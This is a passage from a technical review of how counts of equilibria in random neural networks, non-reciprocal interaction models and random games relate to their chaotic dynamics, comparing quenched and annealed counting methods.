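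Above this strength, Yang and colleagues found exponentially many equilibria, all unstable, but in few directions (less than 4 per cent of them at a strength of 2.5). The annealed growth rate was only slightly higher than the quenched one. They also searched numerically for the equilibria of networks with up to 200 neurons, ten times the size of Galla's enumerations, and the results agreed fairly well with the predicted growth rate. Unlike enumeration, however, such a search can miss equilibria.

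Two equilibria of the same network are more similar than unrelated ones would be, as in Berg's calculation for games. The equilibria fill only a small region of the space of possible activities, and the chaotic motion stays inside that region. Here the equilibria do give useful information about the dynamics, even though the network never settles at any of them.

This finding may not apply to replicator dynamics, because a silent neuron becomes active as soon as its input rises above the threshold, whereas an abandoned strategy has to grow back from a tiny weight. The two systems have the same equilibrium equations but different dynamics, so a count based on those equations cannot determine where either system will go.

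Fournier, Pacco and colleagues (2025), in *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos*, found a weaker connection in a different model. Its variables can be positive or negative and act on one another through random forces. In the main case, these forces are fully non-reciprocal, meaning that one variable's effect on another is unrelated to the reverse effect. Another force pushes all variables towards a common sign. Fournier and colleagues counted equilibria by their average value and mean square, then solved the large-N equations of motion to see which values the dynamics leads to.

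When the common force is strong, the dynamics converges to a stable equilibrium, and the count exactly predicts its average and mean square. The count also gives the point at which this equilibrium becomes unstable and chaos begins. In the chaotic regimes, all equilibria are unstable, and the properties of the most numerous ones don't match those of the dynamics. With a weak common force, the growth rate of the number of equilibria is 0.35 at its peak but only 0.18 at the mean square that the dynamics reaches, so at N = 100 typical equilibria outnumber those with that mean square by a factor of about 20 million. The total force on the variables also stays well above zero, which suggests that the dynamics does not linger near any equilibrium.

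The quenched and annealed counts agree for equilibria whose average is zero. For those with a non-zero average, the quenched count is generally lower, but the two are equal at the mean square that the dynamics reach in one of the chaotic regimes. Fournier and colleagues could not say whether this coincidence has a deeper meaning. The exact agreement at zero average cannot carry over to games, because strategy weights are never negative and so their average cannot be zero.

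The gap can also be much larger than in ordinary bimatrix games, where it is at most 3 per cent. In the model that Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and colleagues solved, the annealed count correctly locates the transition to many equilibria at every degree of reciprocity. But just beyond the transition, the quenched growth rate is (1 − τ)/(1 + τ) times the annealed one, where τ runs from 0 for fully non-reciprocal forces to 1 for fully reciprocal ones. At τ = ½ it is a third of the annealed rate. If penalised games behave similarly, Galla's value of u_c is reliable, but the annealed number and properties of equilibria just below u_c may be quite wrong even for a typical game.
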